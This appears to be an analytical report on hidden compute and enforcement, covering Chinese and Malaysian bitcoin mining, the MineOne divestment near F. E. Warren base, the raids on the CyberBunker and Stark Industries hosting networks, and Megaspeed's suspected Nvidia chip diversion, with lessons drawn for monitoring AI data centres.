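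The rise in the American share of world mining also overstates migration. The share rose from 16.8 per cent in April 2021 to 35.4 per cent in August, but it would have reached 31 per cent if every Chinese mine had closed and nothing else had changed, because the world total would have been smaller. American capacity grew mainly over the following months, from 43 EH/s in August to 71 EH/s in January 2022. By the end of 2021 the network had almost regained its size before the ban.

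Every year, Chinese miners had moved machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 per cent during the 2020 season. Miners who were used to moving within China could also move abroad, though not every destination stayed attractive. Kazakhstan, which had 18 per cent of world mining in August 2021, had repeated power cuts that winter, then raised its taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines.

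### How much is left in China

Mining capacity in China almost tripled, from about 40 EH/s in January 2022 to about 115 in mid-2026. China's share in the table still fell from 21 per cent to 12, because the whole network grew fivefold. The falling share is therefore weak evidence that the government is slowly succeeding against mining. Part of the growth in capacity comes from better machines, which make more guesses with the same electricity.

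The two series also use different methods. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a weighted blend of pool data, mining machine sales and the use of particular control software on the machines. The sales data should help with miners who disguise their connections, but the weights are judgement calls, and outsiders cannot check the company's private data.

Enforcement seems to have had some effect recently. China's estimated mining capacity fell by about a fifth between late 2025 and mid-2026, compared with roughly a tenth for the whole network. Low bitcoin prices were driving miners out of business everywhere, so some of the decline would have happened anyway, but enforcement is a reasonable explanation for the difference. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in Xinjiang in October 2025, and Philpot attributes the loss of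 underground capacity to continuing enforcement there.

If the 115 EH/s estimate is roughly right, China's illegal mines draw between 2.3 and 3.5 gigawatts, since machines in common use need about 20 to 30 joules of electricity for every trillion guesses. That is two to three times the IT power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. It is hard to believe that no official has noticed, and some local officials probably know of mines that Beijing would like to close but prefer to keep selling them electricity. International inspectors would face a similar problem in any country whose government had promised to declare its data centres but whose provinces profited from undeclared ones.

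### Following stolen electricity in Malaysia

Malaysia's illegal miners are mostly electricity thieves. They bypass the meter or tap the power line, so that mining costs them little beyond the machines and the rent. Tenaga Nasional, the main electricity company, can look for them by comparing what it sends into a neighbourhood with what it bills there:

missing electricity = supply through the local transformer − customers' metered use − normal losses in the wires

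An article on MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes the search that follows. A gap under one transformer gives the company a list of streets to check. Teams fly drones with thermal cameras over those streets at night to find buildings that are warmer than they should be, then walk the same streets with handheld sensors that detect unusual electrical loads. The calculation resembles the material balance that exposed Al Hakam, but it is more useful for finding a site because an electricity company can repeat it every day and the result shows roughly where the site is.

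Residents also help find illegal mines. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) reports that people complained about strange birdsong, which turned out to be a recording miners played to cover the noise of their machines.

Tenaga had installed 5.56 million smart meters in Peninsular Malaysia by the end of 2025, the energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told parliament (Free Malaysia Today, *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta*, 2026). The transformer meters were still a pilot project in late 2025. The company also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners and tenants (Eng, *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*, 2025).

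Between 2020 and November 2025, Tenaga uncovered 14,489 premises and lost 5.14 billion ringgit (more than $1 billion), according to The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025). Police and other agencies have seized more than 75,000 machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) counts 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids, or about 25 machines a raid. That many machines would use somewhat under 100 kilowatts. An AI site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use more than a hundred times as much.

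The money figures are less certain than the seizure figures, since Tenaga has to estimate electricity that no meter recorded. The ministry had put the losses from mining at 4.57 billion ringgit up to August 2025, so the total rose by 570 million in three months. That is hard to reconcile with the 700 million a year that a deputy minister gave in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). The higher total seems to include some theft unrelated to bitcoin mining. The 41 million ringgit in Free Malaysia Today's headline may cover only cases found through the new meters, since those were what the member of parliament had asked about.

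The authorities have found the buildings much more easily than the miners. The 14,489 premises led to only 77 investigation papers. Miners rent houses and shops, sometimes with the electricity account in another person's name, and in 85 cases the authorities decided that somebody had misused the account holder's identity. Ministers now urge landlords to make tenants open their own accounts. The maximum penalty for tampering is ten years in prison and a fine of a million ringgit, but it deters few people if investigators cannot tell whom to charge.

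Comparing meters also fails when the operator pays for all its electricity, because the readings then match. The electricity company sees only a customer with high, steady demand, which could equally be a refrigerated warehouse. Anyone who could afford thousands of AI chips would have little reason to steal power. The company's most useful record for finding such a site would be its list of large customers, which investigators could check against satellite images for signs of waste heat and cooling equipment.

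### MineOne buys land in Cheyenne

By October 2023 Chinese companies owned or operated bitcoin mines in at least 12 American states, according to an investigation by The New York Times. One of the mines was in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and belonged to MineOne Partners Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Chinese nationals held a majority of MineOne, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Biden Forces Divestment of Chinese-Owned MineOne Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). In June 2022 MineOne and its affiliates bought about 12 acres of land from Cheyenne LEADS, a local development organisation, and began to equip the site for mining.

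The lot was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls Minuteman III nuclear missiles. In 2018 Congress gave the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, power to review foreign purchases of land near sensitive military sites. Its rules count land within one mile of a listed base as in "close proximity".

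MineOne did not notify CFIUS before it bought the land, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Notification is voluntary for land purchases of this kind, so MineOne probably broke no law. But it took a commercial risk, because filing and receiving approval normally protects a buyer from later action, and a buyer that doesn't file can lose the property years later.

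A tip from the public alerted the CFIUS staff who look for unreported deals to the purchase. The New York Times reported that Microsoft, which ran a data centre next door that did work for the Pentagon, had warned the committee in August 2022, two months after the sale. Microsoft's security analysts wrote that the location could allow China to collect intelligence of every kind, but that they had no direct sign of malicious activity. This warning may have been the tip, but the government did not name its source.

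MineOne then filed a notice, and CFIUS investigated. When a purchase raises concerns, the committee usually negotiates a mitigation agreement, which lets the buyer keep the property under conditions such as American managers or limits on who may enter. In this case it decided that such an agreement "would not be possible", according to Thompson Hine's *President Biden Orders Chinese-Affiliated Company to Divest Itself from Real Estate* (2024), and took the rare step of referring the case to the president.

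### The order of 13 May 2024

Biden prohibited the purchase almost two years after it took place. U.S. Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Prohibiting the Acquisition by MineOne* (2024) named MineOne Partners and three affiliates. Jean's *Biden Orders Chinese-Owned Cryptocurrency Mine Near F. E. Warren To Shut Down* (2024) reported that MineOne had to stop operating immediately and remove its equipment and the improvements it had made. It had 120 days, until 10 September 2024, to sell the land, and the government would supervise the sale and approve the buyer.

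Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base* summarises the order's three reasons: the Chinese ownership, the site's closeness to the base, and the presence of foreign-made mining equipment. The Treasury was concerned that the equipment could help with surveillance and espionage. Nobody in the government publicly accused MineOne of spying, and there is no public evidence that it did. A president may block a deal without evidence of spying if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might threaten national security, and much of that evidence can stay classified.

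The equipment alone is the weakest of the three reasons. Chinese companies design most of the world's bitcoin mining machines, and American miners use them in large numbers, so MineOne's foreign machines did little to distinguish it from its competitors. Chinese ownership alone does not explain the order either, since other Chinese-owned mines operated in the United States without a presidential order against them. The deciding factor was the location. A foreign owner who controls a building beside a missile headquarters can choose who works there and what is on the roof, and a mine gives both the staff and the electronics an innocent reason to be there. A government can find that arrangement unacceptable without believing that spying has started.

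Cheap electricity and a willing local seller could explain MineOne's choice of Cheyenne just as well. Inspectors might have tested the suspicion by opening machines and looking for antennas. But a clean inspection would have shown only that the site was clean that day, so CFIUS would have had to keep checking for as long as MineOne owned the land. This makes the committee's decision that no agreement would work easier to understand, though the government published too little for outsiders to judge whether it was right.

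The mine was probably never covert. A local body had sold MineOne the land, the buildings stood in plain view, and mining was their declared use. Only the ownership was hard to see, because it ran through a company in the British Virgin Islands, and CFIUS established it once it asked. The main failure was that nobody was required to tell CFIUS about the sale, so despite its ample powers it depended on a tip to learn of it.

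Shortly before the order, the American mining company CleanSpark had agreed to buy MineOne's Wyoming sites, and it has since listed Wyoming among the states where it operates. The order forced MineOne away from the base but did not stop its owners from mining elsewhere in the country. They had far less to offer a hostile government than OTRAG, which took its rocket equipment from Zaire to Libya. The most valuable thing on the site was probably the power connection, which stayed in Cheyenne for the next owner.

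## Hosting companies raided in Germany and the Netherlands, 2019 and 2026

A hosting company rents out internet-connected computers that run its customers' websites and programs. German police raided one called CyberBunker in September 2019. For six years its operators had run servers for drug markets and fraudsters from a former NATO bunker. The courts sentenced them to prison but acquitted them of helping with any particular crime. In May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers from a network that they suspect of continuing the business of Stark Industries Solutions. The EU had sanctioned that host a year earlier for supporting Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Part of the raided network was still online a week later.

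### Many customers on one machine

An operator can divide one server into many virtual ones and rent each to a different customer, who receives a password, an operating system and an internet address. An online shop and a fraudster can share a machine without knowing about each other, and the operator can run it without looking at what either stores on it.

The victim of an attack can often see the address it came from. Addresses come in blocks, and a registry called RIPE NCC records who holds each block in Europe. The holder makes its blocks reachable through a numbered network, known as an autonomous system, and buys a connection to the rest of the internet from a larger company, its upstream provider. These records usually lead an investigator to the host. Only the host can match the address to a customer, and only if it has asked who the customer is. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still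 Scanning*, a security company's study of the Stark network, adds that customers often share tools as well as addresses, so an outsider can't easily tell which customer sent what.

Most hosts act on complaints, but some cultivate a reputation for ignoring complaints and police inquiries. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) calls these hosts "bulletproof", a common term.

German law generally protects a host from liability for material it doesn't know about, as long as the host acts quickly once it finds out. The protection is sensible because no host could inspect everything that thousands of customers store. A state that wants to punish a customer must prove what the customer did. To punish the operator, it must prove that he meant to help with a particular crime, that he and others built the business to serve crime, or that he broke a rule that applied directly to him, such as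 a ban on dealing with sanctioned companies. Investigators generally need only a well-founded suspicion to seize servers as evidence.

### The bunker in Traben-Trarbach

CyberBunker began in the Netherlands, where its leader had run a data centre in another former NATO bunker from about 2000. This account comes from the trial court's findings, as set out in BGH (2023), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Dutch investigators became interested in him after firefighters putting out a fire in the Dutch bunker found an ecstasy laboratory. In June 2013 a foundation that he chaired bought 13 hectares of former military land from the German federal government in Traben-Trarbach, a small town in western Germany. The bunker there had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms.

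Nobody hid the building, and a German company openly advertised server space in a nuclear bunker. But the judges could not establish that anyone had rented a server through that company's website. The real customers came through CyberBunker's older site, which gave the impression that the servers were still in the Netherlands. The operators had also registered most of their addresses to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who looked up an address got that company's name. In the terms used for AI sites, CyberBunker concealed both the site's use and the link between that use and the place.

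CyberBunker did not require customers to give a name, and they paid more than 90 per cent of the rent in bitcoin. It promised to host anything except child pornography and terrorism, and to keep customers online "no matter what". The trial court calculated that about 84 per cent of customers used their servers to commit or support crimes, and it established nothing against the rest.

The largest customer described in the judgment was a darknet market, a shopping site that visitors can reach only with anonymising software. Between October 2016 and May 2019 its sellers made 239,617 illegal drug sales, and turnover was about €41 million. In 2019 the market's operators earned €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission and paid CyberBunker €3,735 in rent, so they could easily have afforded another host. A smaller customer, a forum for drugs, counterfeit money and false identity papers, regularly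 changed hosts, sometimes daily, to avoid being traced, and rented from CyberBunker three separate times.

The operators received complaints constantly, left about 80 per cent of them unread and ignored most of the rest. When they replied, they used false names and promised that the abuse would stop, while assuring the customer that they would try to keep the server running. They answered police requests late or not at all. In a few cases they switched a server off after repeated complaints, but only because they feared that their upstream provider would otherwise block their addresses or cut off the whole bunker.

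Action against individual customers had little effect on CyberBunker. Dutch investigators shut down a cannabis market on its servers in October 2014, but the company kept operating for another five years. German police spent most of that time investigating the operators before several hundred officers raided the bunker on 26 September 2019.

### What the operators were guilty of

In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation. The leader received five years and nine months, and the lightest sentence was one year, suspended. The court acquitted all eight of aiding the individual crimes that customers had committed on the servers, and the prosecutors appealed.

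The Federal Court of Justice rejected that part of the appeal on 12 September 2023. Safferling (2023), a law professor, explains the reasoning in a note on the case, *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*. Someone who aids a crime need not know its details, but must recognise its essential features, including what sort of wrong it is. CyberBunker's operators accepted that unknown people would probably commit crimes of some kind, but they didn't know who had rented which server or what for. They learned of specific crimes only afterwards, from complaints and police requests. The judges saw no reason to relax the test for crimes committed online.

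The operators' choice to know so little did not save them from punishment. The promise of anonymity, the unread complaints and the false replies helped to show that they had built the business to shield crime, which was the basis of the conviction that stood. The Federal Court raised the verdict to membership of an organisation aimed at particularly serious crimes. It also held that a host designed from the start to protect criminal activity from the state cannot claim the legal protection that ordinary hosts have.

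German law requires a criminal organisation to have at least three members, so someone who ran a similar host alone could not be convicted on that charge. According to Safferling, the judges noted that parliament had already dealt with possible gaps by creating a new offence, section 127 of the criminal code, which covers criminal trading platforms on the internet. Section 127 would be less useful against a host whose customers were spies.

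The Trier court refused to confiscate the items on the prosecutors' list of seized equipment, apparently because the list was not specific enough. In 2023, four years after the raid, the Federal Court said the trial judges should have specified the items themselves and sent the question of confiscation back to Trier.

### Stark Industries before and after the sanctions

Stark Industries registered in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, ran it through their company PQ Hosting and had servers in many countries. The EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025, accusing Stark of helping Russian state-backed groups by providing services intended to hide their activities from European police and security agencies (European Union, 2025). The sanctions freeze the assets of Stark and the brothers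 and forbid anyone in the EU to supply them with money or other economic resources.

KrebsOnSecurity reported that the EU had sanctioned PQ Hosting too, but the regulation mentions the company only in its description of Stark. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, suggests that this omission may have been a critical gap. It probably mattered less in law, because EU sanctions can also apply to a company that a listed person owns. In practice, a supplier who searched the list for PQ Hosting would not have found an entry.

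Recorded Future reconstructed most of the following sequence from registry records:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Stark passes most of its Russian address blocks to UFO Hosting, a new company in Moscow |
| 8 May | The Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reports the planned sanctions, citing a leaked EU document |
| 13 to 16 May | A new registry entry, PQ Hosting Plus, takes over Stark's main network number |
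| 20 May | The EU lists Stark and the Neculiti brothers |
| 29 May | PQ Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address blocks begin moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 24 June | WorkTitans gets its own network number |

WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm. One email address appeared in the registry records of PQ Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting, which is good evidence that the same people managed the transfers.

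The leak gave the brothers 12 days' warning, but it can't explain the April transfers, which happened more than three weeks before it. They may have expected sanctions anyway, or had another source. A host can also move after sanctions are announced, even without advance warning. The United States sanctioned a similar company, Aeza Group, on 1 July 2025, and by 20 July its addresses had begun moving to another company's network, according to HEAL Security's *Bulletproof Hosting Provider Aeza Group Shifting Their Infrastructure to New Autonomous System*. More than 2,100 moved within days. Having someone ready to disconnect the network on the day of the announcement would therefore have helped more than keeping the EU's plans secret.

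ELLIO and another security company, GreyNoise, each tracked what happened next using their own sensors across the internet, which record uninvited connections, such as those from a program looking for badly protected computers. The sensors show which network the traffic comes from, but not which customer sent it, and they miss customers who never probe other people's machines. Both companies sell protection against such traffic, but their separate measurements agree closely. Activity from Stark's old network stayed high until September 2025 and then fell, while activity from the WorkTitans network rose from late August. GreyNoise found that 24 commercial services for disguising a user's location had used both networks.

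The old network was therefore still busy almost four months after the EU sanctioned its owners, who abandoned it at their own pace. WorkTitans announced 21 address blocks on 4 August 2025 and had 484 by May 2026.

### The Dutch raid

On 18 May 2026 the FIOD, the Dutch agency that investigates financial crime, arrested two men aged 57 and 39. It searched three business premises and two data centres, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. According to the FIOD's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026), "a significant part of the technical infrastructure" had passed to a new Dutch company around the time of the sanctions. The FIOD believes this company was a front for the sanctioned parties and that the older man was its director and indirect owner. It says the younger man's firm supplied the internet connection.

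The FIOD did not name anyone, but the newspaper de Volkskrant and the German newsroom Correctiv identified the companies as WorkTitans and MIRhosting, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026).

The suspected offence is making economic resources available to sanctioned parties, which breaches the Dutch Sanctions Act 1977, according to Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026). This should be easier to prove than aiding a cyberattack. Prosecutors need to show who benefited from the servers after 20 May 2025, but they don't have to match each attack to a server and a customer.

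MIRhosting denies the allegations. It says it gave WorkTitans only space, power and a connection, and could not see the customer's data. This would be a strong defence against a charge of aiding attacks, but it is weaker against a charge of breaching sanctions, because a hosting company can breach them without knowing what its customer's machines do. MIRhosting's owner gives a more relevant defence in KrebsOnSecurity (2026), saying that the hardware and customers had gone to WorkTitans before the sanctions. The registry shows address blocks moving after the sanctions, from 29 May. Both could be true, since a company can hand over machines and contracts before it updates its address records. Even an early transfer would not rule out a breach if the Neculiti brothers went on profiting from the business.

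De Volkskrant also reported that pro-Russian attackers used the two companies' networks more than any others when they tried to overwhelm Danish government websites with traffic in the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025. MIRhosting said it had seen no unusual peaks that week. That does not rule out the newspaper's finding, because attackers who spread their traffic over many networks may send only a modest amount through each.

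KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the authorities had charged the two men, but the FIOD said in its statement only that they were suspected. The Russian trade publication CNews reported in *Власти Нидерландов конфисковали 800 серверов у компании с предположительно российскими корнями* (2026) that both were released after questioning and remained suspects. The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* described the investigation as continuing, and no verdict is publicly known.

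### What the seizure stopped

THE.Hosting told customers whose servers the FIOD had seized that their data could not be recovered. Some of these customers were probably attackers. Check Point, a security company, says that Iranian cyber-espionage groups had also relied on the network. Others may have been ordinary businesses, and MIRhosting's owner complained that closing a legitimate company would hurt many innocent people. Judging by CyberBunker's figures, even a host built for crime may have some lawful customers.

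Probing from the WorkTitans network continued after the raid. ELLIO's sensors recorded about 20 hostile addresses from the network on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was its normal rate. By 26 May about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet, and none had reappeared under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk but had so far not relocated. It also thought that some of the probing came from a separate customer, not the group behind the Danish attacks, so its figures can't show how badly the raid hurt that group.

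Many of the surviving servers were probably outside the Netherlands. In 2025 the WorkTitans address blocks had country labels for Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, though such labels are only a rough guide to where the machines are. The network stayed connected even though MIRhosting said it had suspended its service to WorkTitans, and KrebsOnSecurity had earlier found that WorkTitans had no other connection. Either WorkTitans quickly found another provider or the suspension was incomplete.

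### Sanctions, disconnection and seizure

Each measure acts on a different part of the business:

| Measure | Who can take it | Effect in these cases | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A government or the EU | Almost no interruption to Stark's traffic, but a legal basis for the Dutch raid | Machines, addresses and customers |
| Disconnection | An upstream provider, sometimes under a government order | The threat of it made CyberBunker switch off a few servers | Machines and data, which the operator can connect through someone else |
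| Seizure | The host state | Removed more than 800 Dutch servers and the data on them | Servers abroad, customers' backups and the company's address blocks |

Disconnection is the fastest of these, and hosts have good reason to fear it because it takes every customer offline at once. It works best if other providers refuse the business too. Recorded Future argues that sanctions on such hosts will fail unless RIPE NCC also intervenes. The registry could, for example, freeze transfers of address blocks when the EU sanctions their holder. This would stop the owner from passing the blocks to a new company but leave lawful customers online. Customers could still move to another host, but they would have to rebuild their services under new addresses.

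Seizure is slower than the other two methods and works only within a country's borders, but it alone gives investigators the machines. In October 2026, in a separate case, Dutch police took dozens of servers from a data centre in Limburg. The hosting company is suspected of complicity, according to Nieuws.nl's *Politie neemt servers in beslag bij internationaal onderzoek* (2026). *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that police had obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and were looking for them. Customers can't remove those records, even though they can move their websites to another host in an afternoon.

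A customer training an AI model would find it harder to switch hosts. Copying the model and its software is fairly easy, but the customer would also need hundreds or thousands of suitable chips, and few hosts have that many free at short notice. Seizing an AI cluster would therefore probably cause a longer delay than seizing web servers. This shortage also strengthens the case for licensing rented AI compute, because a customer turned away by one large provider has few others to try.

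## Megaspeed and the missing Nvidia chips, 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company whose affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Malaysia and Indonesia between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia's staff visited its sites in 2025, they counted about 50,000 fewer chips than customs records show arriving. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips to China. The company denies this, and no public evidence settles the matter. Washington began investigating in 2024 but did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Foreign parties on the list can receive controlled goods only under licence. Later that week, a rack of restricted Nvidia chips was discovered in Shanghai, at a data centre with ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The manufacturer says it had sold the rack to a Malaysian firm that is not on the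 list.

### A cloud company with little cash

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese games company, 7Road. In March 2023, five months after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a Hong Kong resident also known as Alice Huang. That November the shares passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company whose sole director is a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025).

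Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Over the next two years it imported hardware worth about 800 times as much. Part of the money came from a 2024 loan, made through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, by Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Speedmatrix pledged its computer equipment and intellectual property as security, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024, but the size of the loan is not public.

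Alibaba was also one of Megaspeed's main customers. Customers often help suppliers pay for equipment, and the loan partly explains how such a small company could buy so much. The loan also gave an Alibaba subsidiary a claim on servers that nobody could legally ship to China without a US licence.

Speedmatrix brought its own servers into Malaysia and installed them in rented colocation space. It got much of its hardware from Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese group Inspur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through server makers and distributors. Aivres knew what it had shipped and the landlords knew how much power their tenant used, but only Speedmatrix knew where every chip was and who was using it.

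### Moved to China or used from China

US officials suspected Megaspeed of diversion, the unlicensed shipment of its chips on to China. They also suspected it of giving Chinese companies remote access to chips that stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia. Diversion was illegal, but renting chips to Chinese companies this way was generally legal until the United States restricted it in November 2026.

The evidence for remote use is fairly strong. Megaspeed leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites, and The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The landlord there, YTL Power, said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connections, and called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". This denial does not address the report that Alibaba was using the chips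 remotely.

Others did the same openly. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a cloud company called Aolani to install about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Nvidia allowed its cloud partners to do up to 49 per cent of their business with Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

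Suspicions of diversion and of remote use need different evidence. Rented chips are still in the building, so an inspector who found every one of them would disprove diversion but not learn who was using them. A government can also end remote use by ordering the cloud company to close an account, but it has no similar way to stop the use of chips that are already in China.

Investigators also asked whether Megaspeed was a Chinese company with a Singapore address, since it might then have needed a licence to receive the chips. Nvidia said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from trade and company records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Singapore's police treated Huang as one of Megaspeed's key controllers in 2025, more than a year after her company had sold its shares in Megaspeed, and concluded that she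 had knowingly played down her role. The shareholder register was therefore a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed, but this doesn't show that anyone in Beijing ran it.

Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the United States was wrong to list it. Alibaba's response addresses diversion, the more serious charge, but not its own remote use of Megaspeed's chips.

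### Comparing imports with known capacity

The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips is based on a comparison Bloomberg published in December 2025. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, treats the difference of 50,000 as the most Megaspeed could have diverted and zero as the least.

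The value and the number of chips are reasonably consistent, implying an average of about $33,800 a chip. In other cases, Epoch AI's figures put an H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, at about $25,000. The Aolani deal works out at roughly $69,000 for each newer Blackwell chip, including its share of the rack. A mixture of old and new chips would average between these prices.

More than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). If Blackwells made up more than half of the chips by number, Megaspeed had imported fewer than 68,000 older chips. Nvidia's staff would then have counted about 80,000 older chips, which is impossible unless the customs records missed some. The figures fit if Blackwells made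 up about half of the imports by value. At $25,000 each, $2.3 billion buys 92,000 older chips, which leaves 44,000 Blackwells at about $52,000 each.

The electricity estimate also assumes a power draw for each type of chip. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s gives 1.2 kilowatts for each older chip, including cooling. The estimate for Blackwells is 2.1 kilowatts each, based on a planned campus on the Indonesian island of Batam that will run up to 170,000 recent Nvidia chips on 360 megawatts, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*. Some of those chips may be of a later type. However, Epoch AI (2026) lists another Batam site with 84,000 H100-equivalents on 72 megawatts of IT power, and if its chips are Blackwells, each draws about the same amount.

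| | Imported | Counted by Nvidia | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips | 92,000 | 82,000 | 10,000 |
| Blackwells | 44,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| All chips | 136,000 | 86,000 | 50,000 |
| Value | $4.6 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Power needed to run them | 203 MW | 107 MW | 96 MW |

Only the chip totals and the $4.6 billion come from records. The split between generations is an estimate that assumes "a few thousand" Blackwells means 4,000, and the other figures depend on that split. If the missing chips were all from the older generation, they would need only 60 megawatts.

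Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts set aside at its largest known site, which was by far its biggest. That site and a few smaller ones could have run the chips that Nvidia counted. To run the missing chips as well, Megaspeed would have needed another site about 40 per cent larger than its largest known one, and nobody has publicly identified such a site.

The best innocent explanation is that the missing chips were in warehouses, where they need no power. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the difference. Megaspeed had a reason to buy faster than it could build, because a US permit system for the region was due to start on 15 May 2025. (President Trump's administration scrapped the system.) Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before that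 date, though a smuggler would have hurried for the same reason. Leaving $2 billion of hardware in boxes for six months while faster models come onto the market is also expensive, but a company that could not get enough electricity might have had no choice.

Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Nvidia made some of its visits before the import count ended in November 2025, when another batch of Blackwells arrived. But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months by then, so timing can't explain much. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia might appear in both countries' records. Megaspeed might have sold chips lawfully to another company in the region, but then it could produce the invoices.

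C4ADS searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It found 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million. The missing hardware is worth more than 100 times as much. Either smuggling on Megaspeed's supposed scale leaves almost no trace in trade data, or much of the hardware never went to China.

The uncertainty also affects estimates of overall chip diversion. If all 50,000 chips reached China, they added about 111,000 H100-equivalents, on Epoch AI's figures. That is almost 40 per cent of the diversion Epoch found in indictments and press investigations up to the end of 2025. But the estimate relies on subtracting the chips accounted for from the total, and as with Iraq's missing growth medium, this doesn't show where the rest went.

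Chips carry serial numbers, so a full count could establish whether any are missing. Megaspeed said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to make a "comprehensive census" of its chips, but it didn't disclose how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A census would be convincing only if the lawyers compared its serial numbers with the suppliers' sales records, because a list of the chips Megaspeed still has cannot show which ones are gone.

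### The US inquiry and the no-sell list

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarised in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Late that year, officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, reportedly visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site and found servers still in shipping crates. Tom's Hardware took this as a sign of plans to send them elsewhere, but a company waiting for space or electricity would be just as likely to keep servers in crates.

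In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, it had announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang.

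Nvidia did not tell the public that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. In mid-November 2025 it said it had confirmed through visits that the chips were "where they are supposed to be", and a month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Outsiders would have read those assurances differently had they known about the no-sell list, which became public only with the joint statement a year later. However, a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution and still believe that nothing is missing.

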